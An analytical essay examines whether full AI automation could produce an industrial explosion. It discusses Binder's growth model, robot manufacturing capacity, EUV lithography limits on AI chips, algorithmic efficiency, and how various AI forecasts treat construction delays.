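All four parts assume that robots can already do the physical work. Binder argues that such robots will follow once AI can do every remote job. Some of those jobs require spatial reasoning and quick reactions, and an AI with these skills could also control a robot. He also doesn't think robots need better bodies. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, which shows that fairly simple machines can do skilled work when something intelligent controls them.

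*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes a very different possibility. Moravec's paradox is that some tasks people find easy, such as walking or picking up an object, are hard for machines. In the paper's illustrative example, physical tasks need ten million times as much computing as cognitive ones, and computing capacity grows by only about 22% a year. AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work only after 92. The ten million is an assumption rather than a measurement. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as the capacity of newly made AI chips has grown recently, the 80-year gap would shrink to less than 18 years, which would still be a long time for AI to do cognitive work but not physical work.

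Robots might not have to do everything. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. This would work well for tasks that people can learn quickly, but it would take longer if the remaining task needed a long apprenticeship, as an electrician's does.

Factories would still have to build capable robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. It examines a scenario in which robots become good enough at the end of 2027 to do most manual work, making demand almost unlimited.

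At first, output would depend on new factories. A robot factory might take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant could take less than a year. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A typical humanoid needs six of one kind. The world makes about three million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think their output could grow 10- to 30-fold under such demand.

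They conclude that manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. These figures assume that people manage and staff the factories, and don't account for robots building robots.

Epoch AI's range can be used to check Binder's transition, in which the economy has 20 million robots about four years after full automation begins. If production grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 robots a year at the end of 2027 to between 5 and 10 million a year at the end of 2030, and kept growing at that rate for another year, factories would have made about 13 to 28 million robots in four years. If production reached only 3 million a year at the end of 2030, the total would be about 8 million. Binder's number therefore fits the more optimistic part of Epoch AI's range, which seems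 reasonable for a scenario in which robots also help build the factories.

History gives some support for a doubling time of about a year. Denain and Rivière found that American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, and production of synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, grew more than fourfold a year. If output of established products like robot arms and drones accelerated as much as is typical in such cases, it would double every 10 to 16 months. But the wartime booms lasted only a few years, while an industrial explosion would have to continue through many doublings.

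### Would anyone reinvest so much?

Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder attributes this to a shortage of workers, since extra factories are of little use without people to run them. Robots could do that work, which would make investment far more profitable. If the economy then reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months.

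Competition could push the share of output that is reinvested higher. Binder calculates that if two equally large countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years. A government that fears its neighbour's army would find this hard to ignore. But rivals could also agree on limits, or voters could demand more consumption now.

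A more immediate problem is that the model assumes perfect investment planning. Its planner knows years in advance what every industry will need and never builds a factory that turns out to be unneeded. Real companies don't have this foresight, and fear of a glut already makes memory and turbine makers cautious. Even if customers paid in advance, the first doubling would probably take longer than it would under a perfect plan.

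### Permits and waiting lists

The faster scenarios in the third part leave out all the time that companies spend on permits and administration. The model also leaves out order backlogs. For example, it counts three months to make a large power transformer, although American buyers wait for years. This omission is reasonable because buyers wait due to a shortage of transformer factories, and the model already includes the cost of building more. But the resulting growth rate describes an economy where supply has caught up with demand, so it can't be used to predict when a transformer ordered today will arrive.

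More factories would not speed up permits. Binder accepts that regulation would slow the build-out but doubts it could stop it. He argues that if one state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state, and if the United States gave them up, China might not. This is convincing for robot factories, which can be built almost anywhere, but less so for power lines, which have to cross particular pieces of land. An automated industry could avoid many of those lines, though, by moving next to its power plants. Forethought suggests that authoritarian governments might have an advantage in an industrial explosion. China's faster construction of power lines is consistent with this, although it has other causes too.

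### What the averages hide

Input-output tables combine many products into one industry. The data on machines and buildings is even coarser, with only about 70 industries, so Binder has to assume that each detailed industry needs as much equipment per dollar of output as its broader group. A robot in the model is 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. The precision reducers that Epoch AI expects to run short don't appear separately.

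Averaging can overstate how fast an industry can grow. Suppose an industry doubles every year except for one essential part, which makes up 1% of its costs and takes three years to double. The part hardly affects the average, but output can't grow faster than the supply of the part unless engineers find a substitute or learn to use less of it. Advanced chips are the most important possible example, and researchers disagree about whether they would hold back Binder's economy.

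### Fuel and minerals

Raw materials seem a smaller problem. Most of the new machines and buildings would be mostly steel, and iron ore is abundant. Copper would be harder to supply. People still use nearly all the copper ever mined, so doubling the amount of equipment means mining roughly that much again. As the ore gets poorer, mines need more equipment per tonne, about 1.4 times as much for an economy twice today's size and 3.3 times as much for one ten times the size. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, though it makes motors and transformers somewhat larger. Binder estimates that, across all metals, poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

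Oil is the exception. Building today's machines, buildings and infrastructure took about 500 billion barrels, and companies could still recover about 1,500 billion more. That is enough to double the size of the economy, but not to make it five times as large. Natural gas would last until the economy was about eight to ten times its present size. There is far more coal, but burning it on this scale would be disastrous for the climate. The economy would therefore have to switch to electricity after two or three doublings, or earlier to protect the climate. If it then relied on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs, Binder expects it to double closer to every two years than every year.

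### Possible or likely?

Vasco Grilo shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on an online forum and commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because an input-output table can't show when robots will be able to do all industrial work, or whether governments will let them. Binder partly agrees, writing that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

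But some of these assumptions matter more than others. Without capable robots, this kind of industrial explosion would not happen. Lower investment, slower construction or a switch to solar power would each lengthen the doubling time, but usually to two or three years rather than decades. The series makes a strong case that growth would be very fast by historical standards if full automation arrived, but leaves open when that might happen. If robots could do all industrial work from January 2032, American electricity supply would first double in 2036 or 2037 under the central estimate.

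## Would advanced chips hold everything else back, and could AI manage with fewer?

Binder's model treats chips as one product among hundreds. But every robot and AI worker in an automated economy needs them, so a slow chip industry could hold back everything else.

### A disagreement about Binder's model

Commenting on the first part of Binder's series, one reader suspected that leading-edge chips would be the main obstacle to doubling the economy's stock of machines and buildings. Doubling chip production every year with today's technology might be very hard. The reader still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion, but thought somebody should study this limit.

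Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, even if computing costs far more than he assumes. He also argued that an economy can make up for long lead times with a larger chip industry. If a fab takes four years to build and the economy doubles every year, its materials sit unused for two years on average, and the economy quadruples in that time. Fabs that would take up 1% of the economy's equipment if they could be built instantly would instead take up about 4%, which would hardly slow growth.

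The critic was not convinced that any amount of spending could expand such a complex industry so quickly, but conceded that chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling rather than the first.

The two were partly answering different questions. The first part of the series assumes the right mix of industries, so somebody must have started building the necessary fabs and optics factories years earlier. The critic was thinking of today's chip industry. Binder's second part does start from today's economy, and he still doubted that chips would hold it back. But he said he had not studied them in detail, and that such a limit might not show up in his figures because they group chips into a larger sector.

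The answer depends largely on how many AI chips the world could make each year and how many an automated economy would need.

### How many AI chips could EUV machines make?

Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated the first number in an early 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He expects the supply of ASML's EUV machines to become the tightest limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029, because power plants and data centres are easier to build.

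His calculation starts with one gigawatt (GW) of data centres full of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which requires about 55,000 wafers from the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from the 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million, so memory needs almost as much EUV time as the processors do.

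Patel assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year (75 × 0.9 × 8,760). One gigawatt of chips therefore takes a year's output from about 3.4 machines, which he rounds to 3.5.

He counts 250 to 300 machines already in use. ASML would add about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 100 a year by 2030, for a total of roughly 700. If they all made AI chips, at 3.5 machines per GW, they could supply about 200 GW of data centres every year.

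That ceiling is much higher than today's level. The AI processors made from TSMC's N3 wafers in 2026 will need about 13 GW. By Patel's method, making them takes about 45 machines, a sixth of those he counts as already in use. If this power requirement doubled every year, it would reach 208 GW in 2030. The ceiling would therefore have little effect on AI companies in 2027, but could stop them from growing at that pace after 2030.

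In practice they would feel it sooner, because phones and computers also need EUV machines, and a machine that arrives late in 2030 will make few chips that year. Still, some very large plans would fit. Patel says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about 180 machines, a quarter of the total.

### What moves the ceiling most

The calculation only multiplies and divides, so a 10% improvement in any input raises the ceiling by about 10%, but some inputs could plausibly change more than others. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, starting from 207 GW, the result without Patel's rounding.

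| Input | Patel's figure | Alternative | Ceiling per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines by the end of 2030 | 700 | 755, if ASML reaches 110 a year in 2028 and stays there | 223 GW |
| Machines by the end of 2030 | 700 | 865, if output keeps growing 30% a year | 256 GW |
| Share of time a machine runs | 90% | 95% | 218 GW |
| EUV passes per gigawatt | 2 million | 1.5 million, if yields rise from 60% to 80% | 276 GW |
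| Wafers per hour | 75 | 150 | 414 GW |
| Share of machines working for AI | 100% | 60% | 124 GW |

Building more machines has a surprisingly small effect by 2030, because so many are already in use or on order. Patel expected ASML to make slightly more than 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. ASML is now looking for ways to make more than 110 in 2028, according to JPMorgan analysts cited in Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*.

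Speed is the most important input and the least certain. ASML rates a current machine at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure, which would raise the ceiling to more than 600 GW. But ASML measures speed under standard conditions, while fabs often expose wafers for longer to get cleaner patterns, and older machines are slower.

A rough check supports Patel's lower speed. In the year to August 2025, fabs made at most 3.5 million wafers at the 3- to 5-nanometre generations. At 20 passes each, these needed up to 70 million passes. A fleet of 275 machines could make about 160 million passes a year at Patel's speed and almost 500 million at ASML's. Memory, other processes and research also use the machines, but they probably don't account for the 430 million passes that would be left at ASML's speed.

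Patel deliberately left future speed improvements out of his calculation. ASML expects the machines it ships in 2027 to have about 12% more capacity each than its 2026 machines. If every year's machines improved that much and ASML made 110 a year from 2028, the ceiling would rise to about 265 GW. Patel also says ASML is raising the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. A stronger source shortens each exposure, so upgrading old machines could add more capacity by 2030 than building extra ones.

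The ceiling is measured in gigawatts, which can be misleading. Suppose engineers reduce the power each chip uses by 20%. One gigawatt then runs 25% more chips, so making the chips for each gigawatt takes 2.5 million EUV passes, and the ceiling falls to about 165 GW. The world would have the same amount of computing as before and need less electricity.

### How many chips would an automated economy need?

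Binder's model estimates the second number. It assumes that one server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022, replaces about 130 workers and draws 12 kilowatts. Replacing all America's roughly 160 million workers would take 1.2 million servers and about 15 GW. TSMC's N3 wafers will supply close to that amount of AI processors in 2026 alone.

If the economy and its need for computing then both doubled every year, it would have to add 15 GW of chips in the first year, then 30, 60, 120 and, in the fifth year, 240. The fifth doubling would be the first to exceed a ceiling of 200 GW a year, which fits the critic's guess. But Binder's figure for computing per worker is very uncertain.

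| Computing per worker | To replace all American workers | When chips become the limit at 200 GW a year |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's central estimate | 15 GW | Fifth doubling |
| Ten times as much | 150 GW | Second doubling |
| A hundred times as much | 1,500 GW | Before the first doubling |

In the last row, even the initial set of chips would take more than seven years to make. The table may also be too optimistic because it allocates all the world's chips to the United States. The world has more than 20 times as many workers as the United States, and replacing them all would take over 300 GW even at the central estimate. But today's chips do several times as much work per watt as the H100, and ASML would keep building machines after 2030.

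Binder acknowledged in his reply to the critic that if AI needed a thousand times as much computing as a brain, its cost could slow growth considerably, though he expected that cost to fall quickly.

The other open question is whether the chip industry could itself double every year. Here the sector averages probably do hide the importance of EUV machines, which are essential but make up only about 2% of the cost of a data centre. The 3.5 machines needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, at $300 million to $400 million each, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion.

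Binder could test this by treating EUV machines as a separate industry, with its own figures for equipment, lead times and current output. American statistics would not be enough, because the machines come from Europe. The most important figure would be how long Zeiss would take to double its mirror production if it had all the skilled workers it wanted.

Patel's explanation for ASML's slow growth suggests the answer depends on robots. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people, all highly specialised, work on these optics at Zeiss. The wider supply chain includes more than ten thousand companies, and many don't believe AI demand will grow as much as AI companies say. With cognitive automation, AI could plan the expansion and help train people, but Zeiss would still need skilled manual workers. With full automation, a robot that had learned to make the mirrors could pass its skill on to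 every other robot. The slow steps would then be polishing, measuring and testing.

The critic's worry therefore seems justified until capable robots exist and for the first years afterward. Binder's reply is stronger in the long run, since no part of an EUV machine appears impossible to make in much larger numbers.

### Older fabs

Not every chip needs EUV, and another commenter under Binder's post suggested that the world could expand production of less advanced chips much faster. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast similarly suggested to Patel that 7-nanometre chips might add 50 or 100 GW. The host assumed that fabs make about 150,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, and that each gives half as much computing as a 3-nanometre wafer.

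Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt gives a smaller gain. The fabs would make 1.8 million wafers a year, as many as 33 GW of Rubin chips would need. At half the computing per wafer, they would provide as much computing as about 16 GW of Rubin chips. That would still more than double the 2026 supply of AI processors, if the fabs' present customers gave up all their wafers and memory makers could supply enough HBM.

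These chips would use much more electricity. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 of its AI chips, uses 2.6 times as much electricity as a comparable Nvidia system for the same amount of computing. Part of the difference comes from Huawei's many optical links between chips, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much extra power an older process requires. At that ratio, matching 16 GW of Rubin chips would take more than 40 GW. China can supply the extra power more easily than the United States, where using these chips would ease the chip shortage but make the power shortage worse.

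Patel thinks performance would fall more than the host's comparison suggests. A large AI model runs on many chips at once, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 160 to serve one of its models. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. When each chip can do less computing, more of the data has to move between chips and racks, which is slower.

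As evidence, he says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times faster than the previous generation, Hopper, although their raw speed is only two or three times higher. But he also points out that both generations use the same manufacturing process, so smaller transistors can't explain that gain. Designers might therefore be able to bring part of it to a new 7-nanometre chip. Patel agrees that some improvements would carry over and others would not.

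Fabs can also make fine patterns without EUV by using multiple patterning. An immersion machine can't print very fine lines close together in a single exposure, so the fab splits the pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another, with extra etching and cleaning in between. Each round takes time on several machines and adds a chance of misalignment. If every extra round spoiled 1% of the chips, 30 extra rounds would cut the yield from 100% to 74%.

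TSMC used this method successfully in its first 7-nanometre process, which went into mass production in 2018. China's SMIC has found it harder. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that about 40% of the newest AI chips SMIC makes for Huawei worked, up from 20% a year earlier. The method isn't the only cause of this low yield, because export controls also limit SMIC's access to equipment. The number of extra rounds rises quickly at finer generations, which was the main reason chipmakers switched to EUV.

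Older processes would therefore be most useful as a stopgap. Companies could start using existing 7-nanometre fabs within months of having a suitable design, and AI could shorten the design work. Patel considers this unlikely, but possible if AI companies become desperate enough for computing power.

### New kinds of lithography

Several companies are trying to print fine patterns without ASML's machines, or to improve the machines with a different light source.

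Canon sells a nanoimprint machine, which presses a patterned mould into a soft coating on the wafer. When Canon launched the machine in 2023, it said the method could print lines 14 nanometres wide, fine enough for the 5-nanometre generation of chips. The first machine went to a research consortium in Texas in 2024. Because the mould touches the wafer, a speck of dirt can damage both, and the damaged mould can then repeat the same defect on every chip it prints.

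In October 2025, the American start-up Substrate showed 12-nanometre features it had printed with X-rays from a particle accelerator. It hopes to make chips in its own fabs from 2028. Another American start-up, xLight, wants to use an accelerator to produce light for ASML's machines and plans a prototype for 2028. A single accelerator could serve up to 20 machines and raise the output of each, but the machines would be no easier to build because they would still need Zeiss's mirrors.

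China is working on its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, though not many. He is more confident that by then China will make its own machines for the older kind of lithography, perhaps 100 a year, but he says that number is a wild guess.

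A sharp test pattern is an early step towards volume production. A new machine also has to place each layer to within about three nanometres of the one below, avoid adding defects over thousands of wafers, and run quickly around the clock. The developer has to build many copies of the machine, and fabs have to adapt their materials and other steps to it. ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s, and Patel says it took another five to seven years to reach mass production. On that schedule, a method that worked as well in 2025 as EUV did then would reach mass production between 2030 and 2032, and most of these ventures were not that far along.

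AI could shorten development by designing better optics and choosing better experiments, but these ventures are unlikely to add many chips before 2030. Faster EUV machines are more likely to add chips in the next few years because fabs already know how to use them.

### Getting more from the same chips

Better algorithms can make AI more capable without new chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each. A commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest ones may have used more.

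In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it then practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The later gains came mostly from reinforcement learning, which also requires chips.

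Ho and colleagues measured this kind of progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They combined the results of many tests into a single scale of capability, then compared it with the computing used to train each model to estimate how much of the improvement came from more computing and how much from better software. According to Epoch AI, reaching the same capability each year takes about one-sixth as much training computing as the year before. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and less than 3 × 10²⁴ in two.

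Other estimates range widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, and finds 16- to 60-fold a year for more recent models. The higher figures measure how fast the compute needed to match another model's capability falls. Matching a capability is easier than reaching a new one, partly because developers can train on the stronger model's answers. These figures are therefore more relevant to a company that wants cheap AI workers than to one that wants to build the most capable model.

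The final training run also uses only a small part of an AI company's computing. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, this costs about $170 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The run would be less than 2% of that. Most of the chips must be used for other work, such as answering users and testing new ideas, so a sixfold saving on the final run would free very few of them.

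### Better algorithms need chips too

Experiments on new algorithms also run on chips, and Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish expects AI to speed up progress by doing more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, but he also calls computing power an important foundation of AI development.

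METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the previous year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that when AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. When he counts those chips separately, AI's share falls below half.

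He uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour and *C* is computing for research. If AI increases labour tenfold and computing stays the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). If both increase tenfold, it becomes ten times as fast. Because the formula has an elasticity of substitution of one, labour alone could speed up progress without limit, but a tenfold speed-up without more chips would require about 66 times as much labour.

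A shortage could therefore slow AI progress by limiting both the size of AI models and the experiments that improve them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models both effects. But its assumptions rule out an explosion of progress from software alone, so it can't show whether AI researchers could make up for the shortage with better software.

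Some algorithms also help only at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives a 10- to 50-fold gain in efficiency at large scale. If companies could never train larger models, they might miss the next advance of this kind. But Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is small. Companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time, so the measured gains mostly don't depend on larger training runs. He asks AI companies to publish the data that would test this.

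DeepSeek shows that a company can do a lot with limited hardware. Despite export controls, it trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI. That is about 4% of the 69 million chip-hours in the example 10²⁶ training run.

### Would cheaper AI need fewer chips?

When AI becomes cheaper, people use more of it. Suppose a task takes one-sixth as much computing as it did a year ago. If people run four times as many tasks, they need a third fewer chips, but if they run ten times as many, they need two-thirds more.

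So far, demand for AI has grown faster than efficiency. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that demand for chips has more than offset the price reductions that better efficiency would have brought. You calculates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic's computing also became six times as efficient every year in all its uses, and chip prices stayed the same, its AI work would grow about 24-fold a year. Better algorithms are therefore unlikely to end the chip shortage while AI companies can sell everything they make.

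Better algorithms could still determine whether chips hold back the rest of an automated economy, because they directly reduce the computing needed to replace a worker. If the computing needed to run an AI worker fell sixfold a year, it would fall tenfold in about 15 months and a hundredfold in about two and a half years. An economy that initially needed 1,500 GW, the most pessimistic estimate, would then need only 15 GW, though AI companies would compete for the chips needed to run robots because they also want them for research.

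## How do forecasts handle these delays, and what would show who is right?

Several forecasts predict that AI will transform the physical world, but they allow very different amounts of time for building. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts chip and power supply up to 2030 in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes superintelligent AI building a robot economy. *GATE* (2025) is an economic model from Epoch AI that people can run with their own assumptions. Ajeya Cotra expects technologies such as molecular nanotechnology after a year or two of work by superhuman AI.

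| Forecast | Assumed AI | Time allowed | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Useful AI products, while people do the building | About two years for a gas power plant | Permits, power contracts and construction |
| AI 2027 | Superintelligence by December 2027 | About a year to reach a million robots a month | Converting and building factories |
| GATE | AI that takes over more tasks as computing grows | No fixed time | Fast expansion costs more |
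| Cotra | A vast population of superhuman agents | A year or two to invent new technologies | Not stated |

### How the four forecasts treat construction

Aschenbrenner expects AI companies to earn enough to pay for the build-out, which doesn't require AI to do any engineering. He calculates that powering a single 100 GW data centre in the United States by about 2030 would take about 1,200 new gas wells. A rig can drill three a month, so 40 rigs would finish in ten months. He estimates that the power plants would cost about $100 billion and take two years to build, and he blames longer delays mostly on permits, environmental reviews and climate commitments. But his two years don't include the wait for a large turbine, which had reached three to five years by 2026.

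In AI 2027, the United States and China set up special zones in 2028 where companies don't need the usual permits. AI instructs the workers there through phones and smart glasses. Rodriguez, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describes how car factories could switch to making robots, which have similar parts. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. If the zones had to supply themselves with everything, their economy would double in about a year, an estimate close to Forethought's. Trade with the rest of the economy makes the zones grow even faster.

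In the scenario, production reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, after one year. Denain and Rivière thought manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year after three years of almost unlimited demand. But the scenario assumes superintelligent managers, and many of its robots may be simpler than humanoids. The world already makes about 570,000 robot arms a year, and 33 million wheeled robots if robot vacuum cleaners count.

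In the scenario, superintelligence can arrive before the factories are built because its authors expect better algorithms to make up for a shortage of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as the time it takes to build a factory. If AI can improve without new factories, slow construction delays its economic effects but not superintelligence.

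GATE turns the delay into a price. Suppose a company adds chips equal to a share *x* of the existing stock each year. Compared with very slow expansion, each unit of computing then costs

((1 + *ax*)^χ − 1) / (χ*ax*)

times as much, where *a* and χ determine how quickly costs rise. With *a* = 1 and χ = 3, adding as many chips in a year as already exist costs 2.3 times as much per chip, and adding four times as many costs 10.3 times as much. Epoch AI justifies the steep rise partly with the 1.6 to 2.2 years it takes to build a fab. But in the model, a buyer with enough money can still get the chips immediately. In December 2026, TSMC had no wafers left at any price.

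GATE also doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks. In the model, AI takes over a rising share of all work, including construction, as computing grows. GATE therefore can't show what would happen if AI did all cognitive work while people still built the fabs.

The first step in Cotra's forecast needs no construction. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper argue that once AI could replace an AI company's employees, the company could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Going from such systems to nanotechnology would also take experiments and equipment, and her "year or two" leaves little time for them. However, she is predicting inventions, so a single working device could prove her right even if mass production took another decade.

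Her longer-term forecast leaves more room for delays. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, she said there was a good chance that the world would change as much by 2050 as it has since people lived as hunter-gatherers. That could still happen even if the first new factories took five years.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has since published another scenario, *AI 2040*. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and has governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with this delay, GDP in the scenario grows by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, according to Rodriguez and Cox. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that this is about the fastest growth possible with today's production methods, and that reaching it takes at least four years of full automation. The scenario therefore needs either much better production methods or full automation by about 2028.

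### Could energy use grow a thousandfold?

People disagree largely because they compare an AI-run economy with different things. In an online discussion about AI timelines in 2023, one commenter saw less than a 0.1% chance that world energy use would grow a thousandfold within 10 to 20 years. It had grown only tenfold in the past century, and its fastest doubling took 18 years, from 1960 to 1978. The commenter added that a large power plant takes five to ten years to build, and that AI could build more plants at once but not finish each one much sooner. Another commenter thought the Manhattan Project would have needed about four years even with a complete blueprint for the bomb.

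The other side pointed out that fruit flies can double their total mass every two days, and argued that a superintelligence might learn to build with biology. One participant suggested that a million superintelligences running an obedient country could design an economy that grows far faster than today's.

A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, which would take 180 years at 18 years each, or 20 days at two days each. For the increase to take 10 to 20 years, energy use would have to double every one to two years.

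Past growth in energy use happened when people did the work and bought only the energy they needed, so it is poor evidence about an economy with unlimited workers. A power plant takes five to ten years to build, which delays the first extra electricity, but a country can start many plants at once.

Fruit flies, like duckweed, show that very fast self-copying is possible when food is plentiful, but an industrial economy has to produce its own steel and copper. AI 2027 adds a closer comparison, a car factory that produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. However, the comparison leaves out the mines and steel mills that supply the factory, and the factory doesn't produce more car factories.

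Binder's calculation is better evidence than either comparison because it accounts for what each industry needs from the others. If the first doubling took four to five years and the next nine took one to two years each, energy use would grow a thousandfold in 13 to 23 years. The forecast is therefore more plausible than the historical record suggests, but only if full automation comes first and growth can continue throughout that period.

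Heat might stop this growth sooner. The world uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts. A thousand times that would equal about 12% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. GATE limits computing to the energy in 1% of that sunlight, partly because of the heat it would release, which is only about 80 times today's total energy use. Much of a thousandfold increase would probably have to happen in space.

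### Estimating one technology at a time

Epoch AI considers comparisons with organisms weak evidence. It also warns that economic totals can leave out what matters, since we could know that world GDP had risen a hundredfold and still not know whether anyone could build nanotechnology. In July 2026 it proposed taking one precisely defined technology, fixing the assumptions about the AI, and then estimating the time or resources needed.

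Engineers have done similar studies without the assumptions about AI. For example, Armstrong and Sandberg used an existing design for self-copying space probes to argue that humanity could start colonising the reachable universe within decades.

One objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI replies that a forecaster can start by considering a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts. If they could build something within three years, smarter AIs could too. If they probably couldn't, the estimate at least shows which further abilities would change that. Epoch AI admits that it picked examples that support its case, such as Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed communications satellites about 19 years early.

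This method would work well for EUV machines. Suppose the goal is to make 220 standard machines a year, double the 110 that ASML plans for 2028. Assume that AI takes over all desk work at ASML and its suppliers in January 2027, people still do the physical work, customers pay in advance, and Zeiss and ASML need new buildings. The times below are rough guesses, based partly on how long other factories took.

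| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Design the buildings and get permits | 3 months | 6 months |
| Construct them | 18 months | 30 months |
| Install equipment and train workers | 6 months | 12 months |
| Make the first optics | 6 months | 12 months |
| Assemble and test the first machines | 4 months | 5 months |
| Total | 37 months | 65 months |

ASML would reach the new rate between early 2030 and mid-2032. Design and permits take up less than a tenth of the total time, so speeding them up would hardly help.

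Other assumptions matter much more. If capable robots were available from the start, construction might take nine months and installation two, which would reduce the fast case to 24 months. If AI found a way to double output in existing buildings, the first two steps would disappear and the fast case would take 16 months. A researcher who wants to improve this estimate should first find out how many more mirrors Zeiss could polish and measure in its existing buildings.

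### Have forecasters been too cautious?

Most forecasts of AI's abilities have been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

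AI has advanced faster in mathematics than most forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Some forecasts were accurate, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, was 40%, close to the actual score of 40.7%. The survey's largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 82% instead of the expected 62%.

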